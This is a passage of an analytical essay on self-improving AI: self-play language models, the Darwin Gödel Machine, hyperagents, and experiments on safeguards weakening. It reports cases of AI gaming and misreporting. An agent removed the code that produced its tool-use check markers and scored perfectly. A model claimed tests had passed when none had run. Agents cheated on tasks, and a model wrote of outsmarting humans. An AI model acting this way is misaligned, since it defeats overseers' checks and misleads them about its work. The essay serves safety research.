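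In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and got a stronger player. The design was also simpler than earlier versions, with one network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky had based most of his case for foom on AI that improves its own design, but people had designed AlphaGo Zero. He concluded that progress could be startlingly fast even before such self-improvement began.

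Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like a sorting algorithm or linear regression. He argued that such tools beat people at particular tasks, but most real problems need complicated combinations of them, and finding another one is little evidence of how soon we will have all the tools we need. He doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He thought progress averaged over all those tasks had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

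The estimate of centuries looks poor in hindsight. Yudkowsky's point about simple designs has held up better. A few years later Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to found the AI Futures Project, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design and a great deal of computing power beat more specialised programs. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as the product of many small improvements, which is closer to Hanson's view.

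Neither history settles whether one system could get far ahead of all others, and AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence on that question because Go allows unlimited practice with automatic, perfect scoring. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system. He expected sceptics to fall back on the assumption that the real world contains facts that AI cannot learn quickly, and he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. Language models that set their own exercises provide some evidence against it, because they extend self-play to subjects where someone has to build a way to check the answers.

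### Exercises that a computer can mark

Computer code is a natural place to start because running a program shows what it does. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, one language model both writes the exercises and solves them. It writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the correct output. Given part of this material, the model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. For the last exercise, the computer holds back half the examples, so a program that only reproduces the examples shown to the model will fail.

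As solver, the model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. As task-writer, it earns a reward that depends on the solver's success rate, r:

task-writer's reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

The task-writer receives a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 for one it gets right in six. It receives nothing for tasks that the solver always or never gets right. The formula gives the highest reward for tasks the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, the reward for old tasks falls and the task-writer has to find harder ones.

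The model started with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard coding and mathematics tests, 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had been trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people. The mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although all the exercises were about code.

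"Zero" refers only to this last stage of training. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and its gains depended heavily on what it knew. Among three sizes of the same coding model, the smallest gained 5.7 points, the middle one 10.2 and the largest 13.2. On tests similar to its own exercises, the smallest seemed to stop improving after about 200 training steps. A model from Meta's Llama family gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from practising on problems made by humans.

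Learning to set better exercises also contributed much less to the improvement than practice with reliable marking did. Another 7-billion-weight model gained 7.0 points with the full method, and it still gained 5.6 when Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve tasks, not to write them.

### What one alarming trace can show

Zhao and colleagues also reported an unexpected output from the Llama model. At step 132 of training, it wrote a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function. The plan's stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. They mention several worrying examples but print only this one.

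The passage looks less sinister given the instructions the model was probably following. The model seems to have been acting as the task-writer, which was told to create a puzzle that was hard to work out, described as an IQ test for a "test subject". Outsmarting whoever attempts the puzzle is close to the assignment, though the remark about less intelligent humans goes beyond it.

One trace shows that a model trained this way can produce such language without being asked to. It does not show how often this happens, whether the words affected anything the model did, or whether self-play caused them, since the same model might have written similar things before the training. Answering those questions would take a large sample of traces from before and after training, and a test in which a hostile aim could lead to a harmful action. Better evidence comes from other researchers, who have since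 measured whether self-training weakens a model's safety training.

The trace points to a gap in the method. The rewards depended on format, correctness and difficulty, so training could reward a plan to outsmart humans as highly as any other plan that led to a good puzzle.

### A model that writes its own study notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write material for updating its own weights. Their method, SEAL, has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes listing its implications, and a short training run updates the weights using those notes. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model learns to write better notes by training on the ones that led to the best answers.

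The measure of success is the updated model's score on questions that people had already written. The first column of results below shows the percentage of correct answers after the model learned a single passage, and the second shows it after the model learned 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
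| Passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of the outer loop, the model's own notes were slightly more useful to it than notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds added little.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles, where the model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to make those choices. But the test covered only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them when people chose the settings.

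SEAL's main weakness is forgetting, and a system that loses most of what it learned in earlier rounds cannot build on them for long. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages got steadily worse but did not collapse completely. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) found a near-complete collapse in its own test, in which SEAL kept only 1.3% accuracy on earlier material. Rewarding the model for remembering raised that to about 20%.

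The method is also slow. Testing each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and examining a new version of the model. One round used five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, which would take two to three hours to test one at a time.

The model in SEAL has less freedom than the term "self-adapting" suggests. In principle a model could write any code for changing itself, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, but SEAL lets it choose only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. The boldest change that Zweiger and colleagues propose is to let the model write its own test questions, so that it could learn from text that comes without any. The model would then write both its training data and the test of what it learned, and nobody outside the loop would check that the test was fair.

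### Why the gains level off

Language models that learn from exercises they write themselves tend to stop improving, although in principle nothing limits a model that can always write itself a harder one. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model writing the exercises learns to hack its reward. Over a long run, it drifts towards exercises that are complicated but not useful, and that still earn reward for difficulty.

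To fix this, they had the language model also judge whether each exercise would help with the problems it was meant to prepare for. They tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than one with 671 billion that had four attempts at each. So the plateau is not a fixed limit, at least where the marking is perfect.

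Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, ran into the same problem when they trained without human data. They started two networks from random weights. One wrote small programs, and the other learned to predict what the programs would print. Rewarding the first network for writing programs that were hard to predict failed, because a program that prints random characters is as hard to predict as possible but teaches nothing. They instead rewarded programs that changed the learner in the direction it had already been changing, on the theory that the effects of learning real patterns add up over time and the effects of noise do not.

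The learner got steadily better at predicting ordinary text, images and speech as the researchers used more computing power, although it had never trained on any of them. This result is an early demonstration and far from a useful language model. People also still used samples of real text and DNA to choose the training settings. But the method comes closer than Absolute Zero to learning from scratch, as AlphaZero did.

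In *CompassPlay* (2026), the task-writer earned a similar reward for exercises that moved the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems. When it could see the reference proofs, it learned to copy them. Rewarding novelty reduced the copying, but novelty is hard to measure. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes exercises that look different but require the same skills, and others that return to old themes after a few rounds.

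*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews work which found that the filter deciding which exercises enter training can matter more for stability than the design of the reward. It also covers "model collapse", in which repeated training on a model's own output can narrow what it produces.

A weak judge of answers is even worse. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Agent0, a system that has no answer key and treats the model's most common answer as correct. If a model makes the same mistake in six out of ten attempts, the system marks that mistake as correct, and training makes it more common. This is probably why most self-play with language models has stayed in code and mathematics, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes.

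### Wider tasks, weaker judges and tools

Researchers are now applying self-play to the kind of work that agents do. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model puts bugs into real software projects and then learns to fix them. It did better than versions that learned from problems people had described. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. An agent that practised only on tasks it had set itself completed 59.67% of the test tasks, slightly less than the 62.65% completed by one that practised on tasks set by people. Training on self-set tasks first and then on tasks set by people raised the result by 6.55 points over training on the latter alone.

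Results are harder to check reliably as self-play moves to broader tasks. A finished game of chess has a definite result, but a bug fix can pass every test and still be bad if the tests missed something. In subjects without a reliable check, the judge may be another model or a vote, and both are open to reward hacking. This makes self-play a less dependable way to gain ability. It also makes self-play harder to oversee, because a rising score may only mean that the model is getting better at fooling the judge.

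These systems differ from AlphaZero most in what they can access. Even Absolute Zero produced programs that a computer would run, so Zhao and colleagues rejected any that used certain sensitive packages. Such a list blocks only the packages someone thought to include. The bug-fixing agents worked in sandboxes, which are a stronger precaution. Other systems make outside access part of the training. Agent0 rewards its task-writer for exercises that make the solver use tools, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a "searcher" that looks for new examples to learn from.

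An inability argument is still reasonable for these experiments, because the models were mostly small, their tasks were narrow and their developers controlled what the models could access. But unlike the argument for AlphaZero, this one depends on circumstances that other people can change. Zhao and colleagues released their trained models publicly, and anyone who downloads one can connect it to a web browser, a company's files or an email account without further training.

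## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version and builds on the versions that still work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent's score on a standard test of software repair rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. Unlike self-play, which changes a model's weights, this system rewrites only the scaffold around them. It is named after the Gödel machine, an older and much stricter design.

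### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms, formal statements that it takes as true. These describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility function, a formula for how well it is doing. For each possible rewrite, the searcher tries to prove that:

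utility of switching to the new code now > utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so the proof shows that switching now is better than either waiting or keeping the old code. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should leave at once, before working out the best route.

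Under the same rule, the machine can replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one, so it cannot adopt a bogus goal that promises easy rewards. No system built since offers such a guarantee. The guarantee is still only as good as the goal and axioms the machine starts with. Schmidhuber saw no reason why a machine with a hundred years to run should not spend ten of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. Requiring a proof of usefulness would not prevent this unless the utility function accounted for harm to people.

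Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One limit comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem: any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The machine therefore has to ignore some helpful changes because it cannot prove that they help.

Time is the bigger obstacle in practice. The initial searcher runs programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. With 10 possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time, so finding a proof this way could take around 10²⁰ times as long as running the right program alone. The machine may speed up its searcher, but it first has to find a proof that doing so is useful. Schmidhuber left open which ready-made theorems would make a practical version possible.

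A language-model agent adds another difficulty, because nobody can write down axioms that predict how it will behave. Zhang and colleagues point out that even an extra tool may not help a coding agent, since a tool designed for one set-up can confuse the agent in another. They therefore tested changes to the agent instead of trying to prove that the changes would help.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

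The process starts with a single agent, made of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views files and overwrites them. An archive stores this agent and every working descendant. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a parent. The program picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. Diagnose a weakness. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
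3. Edit. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a child. The parent stays in the archive.
4. Test the child. It attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On the harder of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents then attempt another 140.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

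Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it has. An agent that solved 50% and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solved 40% and has no children gets 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to be chosen.

The acceptance test requires only that a child runs and can still edit code, so a child can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the children passed this test in the run on the harder benchmark. A Gödel machine would reject a change that made it worse, but Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep mediocre agents in case they had better descendants. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their parents.

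### How much the self-editing contributed

The researchers used two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. The best agent raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

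The edits were the kind a programmer might make. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores below are higher than the score on the full benchmark because they are for a subset of it.

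| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In a version without recursion, the starting agent made every edit, so the editor never improved. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Most of the progress therefore came from trying many edits and keeping a varied archive of the results, and the rest came from agents editing their own code. Removing the archive reduced the gains far more, because one poor edit then held back everything after it.

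These comparisons are not very precise. The only repeated runs reported are three of the full method on Polyglot, which averaged 40.7%. The budgets were also unequal. On SWE-bench, the runs without self-editing or without the archive each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full method.

The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. When the researchers replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point with either Claude model. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

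The agents could not change the model's weights, the benchmarks, the instructions for diagnosing weaknesses, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping children. Zhang and colleagues imagine later versions that rewrite their own training code.

### The agent that defeated its own check

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a long exchange, the model sometimes stopped using its tools and made up the results. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

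To detect this, the agent's code wrote a marker into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the marker also appeared in the model's text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and received a score of up to 2, based on whether it avoided imitating tool calls and whether it used its tools every time.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried fixes such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could no longer copy a marker into its text, so the check found nothing, although the underlying fault remained.

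The edit does not prove that the agent meant to cheat. A comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a more structured log, which would have stopped the check from working whatever the reason for the change. The score was still perfect, so selecting by score would have ranked this agent as the best of the run.

The agents could not see the checking functions. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of reward hacking was more frequent when agents could see them. Hiding the functions was not enough, because the functions relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. An acceptance test for a self-editing system, and everything the test depends on, needs to be out of the system's reach.

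In the main experiment, the model that diagnosed weaknesses could read the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could in principle have passed the answers to the agents. The researchers checked logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

### Whether the safeguards were needed

All the agents ran in sandboxes with limited network access and no ability to change the host computer. Each run had a strict time limit. The agents worked only on coding benchmarks and their own Python code, and the archive recorded every edit so that people could review or undo it. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their work "was never unsafe", but they add that larger versions could be.

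These safeguards were not necessary to prevent a permanent loss of control. The best agent failed half of a set of software repair tasks, so an inability argument was enough to rule out anything as ambitious as escaping and resisting shutdown.

The sandbox was still necessary for more ordinary reasons. In every round, agents that could execute any command ran code that no person had reviewed. About half of the new agents were broken. On a computer with real files and passwords, one bad edit could have deleted data. The researchers had warned the diagnosing model against one type of endless loop because it could leave an agent stuck. A sandbox costs very little next to a $22,000 experiment, so using one early was easy to justify.

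The record of edits also let the researchers trace the perfect score to the missing markers. The system was slow enough for a person to read every edit, since it produced eighty new agents in two weeks, or about six a day. Edits did not need human approval to take effect, but this mattered little while the results stayed inside the sandbox.

The inability argument would not hold for long, however. Replacing the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved the best agent's score by more than nine points without any further self-editing. The code is public, so anyone can run it with a much stronger model and no sandbox. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future system could have a part it cannot modify, which can evaluate and halt the rest.

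### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. Improvement in other fields doesn't carry over in this way. An agent that learns to write better poems, for example, does not get better at improving its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) dealt with this by making the improvement procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which reads past results and rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own instructions. The archive works as before. The main experiments still kept the model's weights, the tasks, the evaluation and the method of choosing parents fixed.

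On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which people had designed for coding. The researchers also tried two other kinds of work. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robot training, it wrote the reward function that a simulated four-legged robot learned from. It practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median test scores from five runs:

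| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, not adapted | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people had adapted by hand was also not statistically significant. The result does show that hyperagents can work without this manual adaptation, which an engineer would otherwise have to do for each new field.

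The best evidence that hyperagents get better at making improvements comes from a test in a new domain. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, and froze their meta agents. They gave each one 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

The resulting graders scored 0.630, while those made by the original meta agent scored zero. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so the useful part was the procedure for making improvements. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero on this test.

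Some of the learned procedures look like ordinary research habits. The hyperagents had written themselves a tool for tracking scores and a memory for notes. In one note, they recorded that a change to the paper reviewer had gone too far: the new version accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy had dropped from 61% to 52%. They tried to correct this in the next edit.

It is less clear whether such gains compound. After editing their meta agents for another 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 in mathematics grading. Hyperagents that began from scratch scored 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience gave the agents an initial advantage, but it may not have raised the score they could eventually reach. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

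The researchers' safeguards resembled the earlier ones: sandboxes without general network access, limits on time and computing power, test tasks hidden from the agents, and full public logs. They warn that such measures may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems grow more capable, because they could change faster than people can audit them. The systems had not outpaced auditing in these experiments, which ran for 100 or 200 rounds with published logs. But the researchers also want to let future hyperagents edit how parents are chosen and how agents are evaluated, and they have some early results on choosing parents. They acknowledge that keeping both parts fixed makes the experiments safer. Given the episode with the markers, the evaluation should be the last part that agents are allowed to edit, if they are allowed to edit it at all.

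### Stronger successors

An agent with a high score may still produce weak descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a possible parent by how well its descendants perform as a group (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this method and gives agents better evidence for each edit. An agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks, or compare its failure at a task with another agent's attempt at the same one.

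Using a small, openly available model, the Mendel machine raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to about 93%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, it went from 68.3% to 78.3%, a gain of only six tasks, while the Huxley machine reached 73.3%. The starting score matters more than the six-task gain. A simple agent with a newer model began well above the level the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached after 80 rounds, so better models had contributed more than self-editing.

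Liu and colleagues ran their agents in containers with no network access. They warn that a faulty or hostile edit can persist in an agent's descendants. Other researchers have measured how safeguards erode over many updates. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) recommends testing on unseen tasks, rerunning old tests after every change, keeping versions separate, and being able to roll back.

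AIDE² has a much stricter test for accepting new versions. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to improve an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and designing algorithms. This is one part of fully automating AI research. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but a private score on hidden data decides whether a new version replaces the old one. Every version has the same budget, so a new one cannot score higher by using more resources.

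In eight days, AIDE² tested 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which had played no part in the selection.

Reward hacking also fell, though it remained common. On a separate set of programming tasks, the improved agent cheated on 32%, down from 55%, while the engineers' agent cheated on 39%. Nobody had selected directly for less cheating. The private score probably helped, since it used hidden data, where tricks that raise only the public score don't work.

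AIDE² is less recursive than its description suggests. In the main run, an agent built by engineers proposed all the rewrites, using a stronger model than the agent it was rewriting, and was never itself improved. When Srikanth and colleagues gave that role to one of the evolved agents, it kept finding improvements. But the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether it was better at rewriting than the engineers' agent.

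## Experiments on whether safeguards survive self-improvement

Self-improvement can weaken an AI system's safeguards even when nobody attacks the system and it has no harmful aim. Researchers have shown this in agents far too weak to escape human control. The results matter for stronger systems because a developer who builds a safeguard early is counting on it to keep working in later versions.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, survey this research and describe the problem as "safety-property erosion," in which repeated updates weaken a constraint that used to hold, even as the system gets better at its tasks. They imagine two coding agents that find a way around a permission check. One gives an unsafe answer and keeps no record of it. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill and earns a high score with it. Only the second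 failure carries over into later work. To tell erosion from a fault that was always there, researchers have to run the same safety test before and after the system changes itself.

### Four routes to weaker safeguards

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that change their weights, their memory, their tools or their workflow, which is the sequence of steps an agent follows on a task. On three of these routes they measured safety before and after:

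| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (four Absolute Zero models) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0–70.5% | 57.0–63.5% |
| Weights (two of them, trained for coding) | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% and 32.5% | 0.6% and 5.0% |
| Weights (a computer-use agent) | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory (a coding agent) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
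| Workflow (a coding system) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The four Absolute Zero models, with 7 or 14 billion weights each, had learned from coding exercises they wrote themselves. The researchers made 14 comparisons of the models' safety before and after this training, and safety fell in all of them. In one, the score for safe responses fell from 64.0% to 59.5%, a difference of only 18 of 400 requests that could be chance on its own. When the researchers repeated the training and tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Two of the four models had started as base models, which have had only the first stage of training, so nobody had designed the caution they lost as a safeguard.

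The computer-use agent, which also had 7 billion weights, practised on tasks of increasing difficulty. On tests with phishing websites, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. It did improve on one type of test, which involved the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

The largest fall in refusals came from memory, with no change to the weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model, worked through 50 software repair problems three times and wrote down strategies. With those notes in its instructions, it refused only 54.4% of requests for malicious code. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the other 25% of responses were neither refusals nor successes. Some of the fall may come from placing a block of coding advice before the request, regardless of what the agent had learned.

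Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, one agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings.

The workflow result is explained by how the system chose its answers. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless programming problems, it made three attempts at each task and tended to choose the most detailed one. This is sensible for ordinary code, but when someone asked for malicious code, the most detailed attempt was often the most harmful.

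Shao and colleagues tested tool-making by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could write a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it in a riskier second one. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The test is evidence that agents write insecure tools, but it can't show whether their safety declined because it didn't compare them with earlier versions of the agents.

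Most of these measures concern refusals, which are an imperfect stand-in for safety. A refusal rate measures how often a system turns down bad requests, not whether people can still control the system. A model could refuse every malicious request and still resist correction, or do the reverse. None of the agents in these experiments resisted control. The closest case is the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed the markers used to check it, but that edit did not prevent anyone from stopping the agent.

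### Newer models in a personal assistant

Safeguards also erode in newer and larger models, though how much depends on how researchers choose the tests. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. They ran it on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, and on Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The assistant could rewrite its operating rules, memory procedures or tools after feedback on ordinary tasks. The researchers then gave the same later tasks to this assistant and to a copy that could not change itself.

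In the final set of 720 tests, the self-changing assistants completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed copies. The self-changing assistants also had 316 safety failures. The fixed copies had none, because the researchers had searched for tasks that the fixed copy handled safely and the changed one did not.

Counting every task tried during the search gives a fairer comparison. The self-changing assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and the fixed copies in 833, or 24%. These tasks still came from a search for failures, so neither figure is a normal failure rate. The gap of eight percentage points is better evidence that the self-made changes did some harm.

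The changes were usually reasonable responses to the feedback. In one case, a tool had hidden sensitive details by default, and an assistant rewrote it to hide them only on request.

### When training leaves safety intact

Safety does not always decline. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) examined models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Absolute Zero uses the same kind of reward, but in this study people chose the problems. On five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, whereas it rose by 24.8 points in models trained instead to imitate worked solutions.

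They also worked out when safety should hold. In their model of the training, the new probability of a line of reasoning is proportional to:

old probability × e^(g/β)

Here g is how often that line of reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If safe and unsafe lines succeed equally often, training raises the probability of both by the same factor and safety does not change. Suppose instead that each starts with a probability of 50%, but the safe line succeeds 60% of the time and the unsafe one 80%. With β = 0.1, the safe line's probability falls to 12%.

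The condition is plausible for school mathematics, where unsafe behavior doesn't help a model find the answer, but it fails wherever a safeguard interferes with the task.

Safety also eroded in some cases in this study, even though the average improved. The improvement came from two trained versions of one mathematics model, which had initially given harmful responses to 62.6% of the 1,000 requests in the largest set. On the same requests, the harmful response rate of the biggest model that Cho and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, with 32 billion weights, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. This increase is much closer to what Shao and colleagues found.

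Training can also improve safety if developers reward it directly. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning aimed at safety gave the best safety scores of the methods compared. The score on a set of hard science questions hardly changed, rising from 49.2% to 49.7%.

### How an acceptance test loses backup safeguards

A safeguard can work perfectly and still disappear if the acceptance test scores only task success. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied this in agents that rewrite their own scaffold. Designers often give a scaffold several overlapping safeguards, so that one still works if another fails. The overlap also hides losses, because when an agent deletes one safeguard, the others still prevent the harm and a test of the new version shows nothing wrong.

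In the main experiment, an agent ran errands in simulated apps, using notes that contained passwords. In some tasks, the note held another user's password. Four written safeguards protected against misuse:

- a label on each note naming its owner
- a rule to use a password only if it matched the requester's own
- a rule to check the account after logging in
- a rule never to act for anyone else

The researchers measured misuse for all 16 combinations of these safeguards. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either the label or the password rule alone kept misuse below 1% of the trap tasks, compared with 69% with no safeguards. They counted a scaffold as protected if misuse was 5% or less, and defined its "margin" as the smallest number of further deletions that could leave it unprotected. The full scaffold had a margin of two, because removing both the label and the password rule raised misuse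 to 5.8%.

Each run lasted up to eight rounds. In every round, the researchers proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard from those remaining, and the acceptance test compared the old and new scaffolds on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap. Deleting a safeguard that had a working backup caused new misuse in 1.6% of trap tasks, so a test with four trap tasks had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.984⁴) of showing any new misuse.

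So and colleagues compared several acceptance tests, with six runs each. The last column shows misuse when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used the final scaffold.

| A change passes if | Runs that lost protection | Average margin left | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It solves more tasks, with no new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
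| It solves more tasks and passes 120 extra misuse tests | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and stays safe with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| It solves significantly more tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The first test accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, mostly through luck, since a scaffold that is no better will often score slightly higher on 40 tasks. Requiring a statistically significant gain cut this to 4% but also rejected most small improvements. A change that raised task success by 7.5 points passed the stricter test 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the first test. A 27.5-point gain still passed the stricter test 91% of the time.

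The 120 extra tests prevented open misuse, but a single deletion would have removed the protection from five of the six final scaffolds. This matters if someone later runs the scaffold on a different model. One scaffold that had lost three safeguards allowed misuse in 2.5% of trap tasks with DeepSeek, 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, and at most 5% with two stronger models. But Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so few people would choose it for this job.

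### When deleting a safeguard really helps

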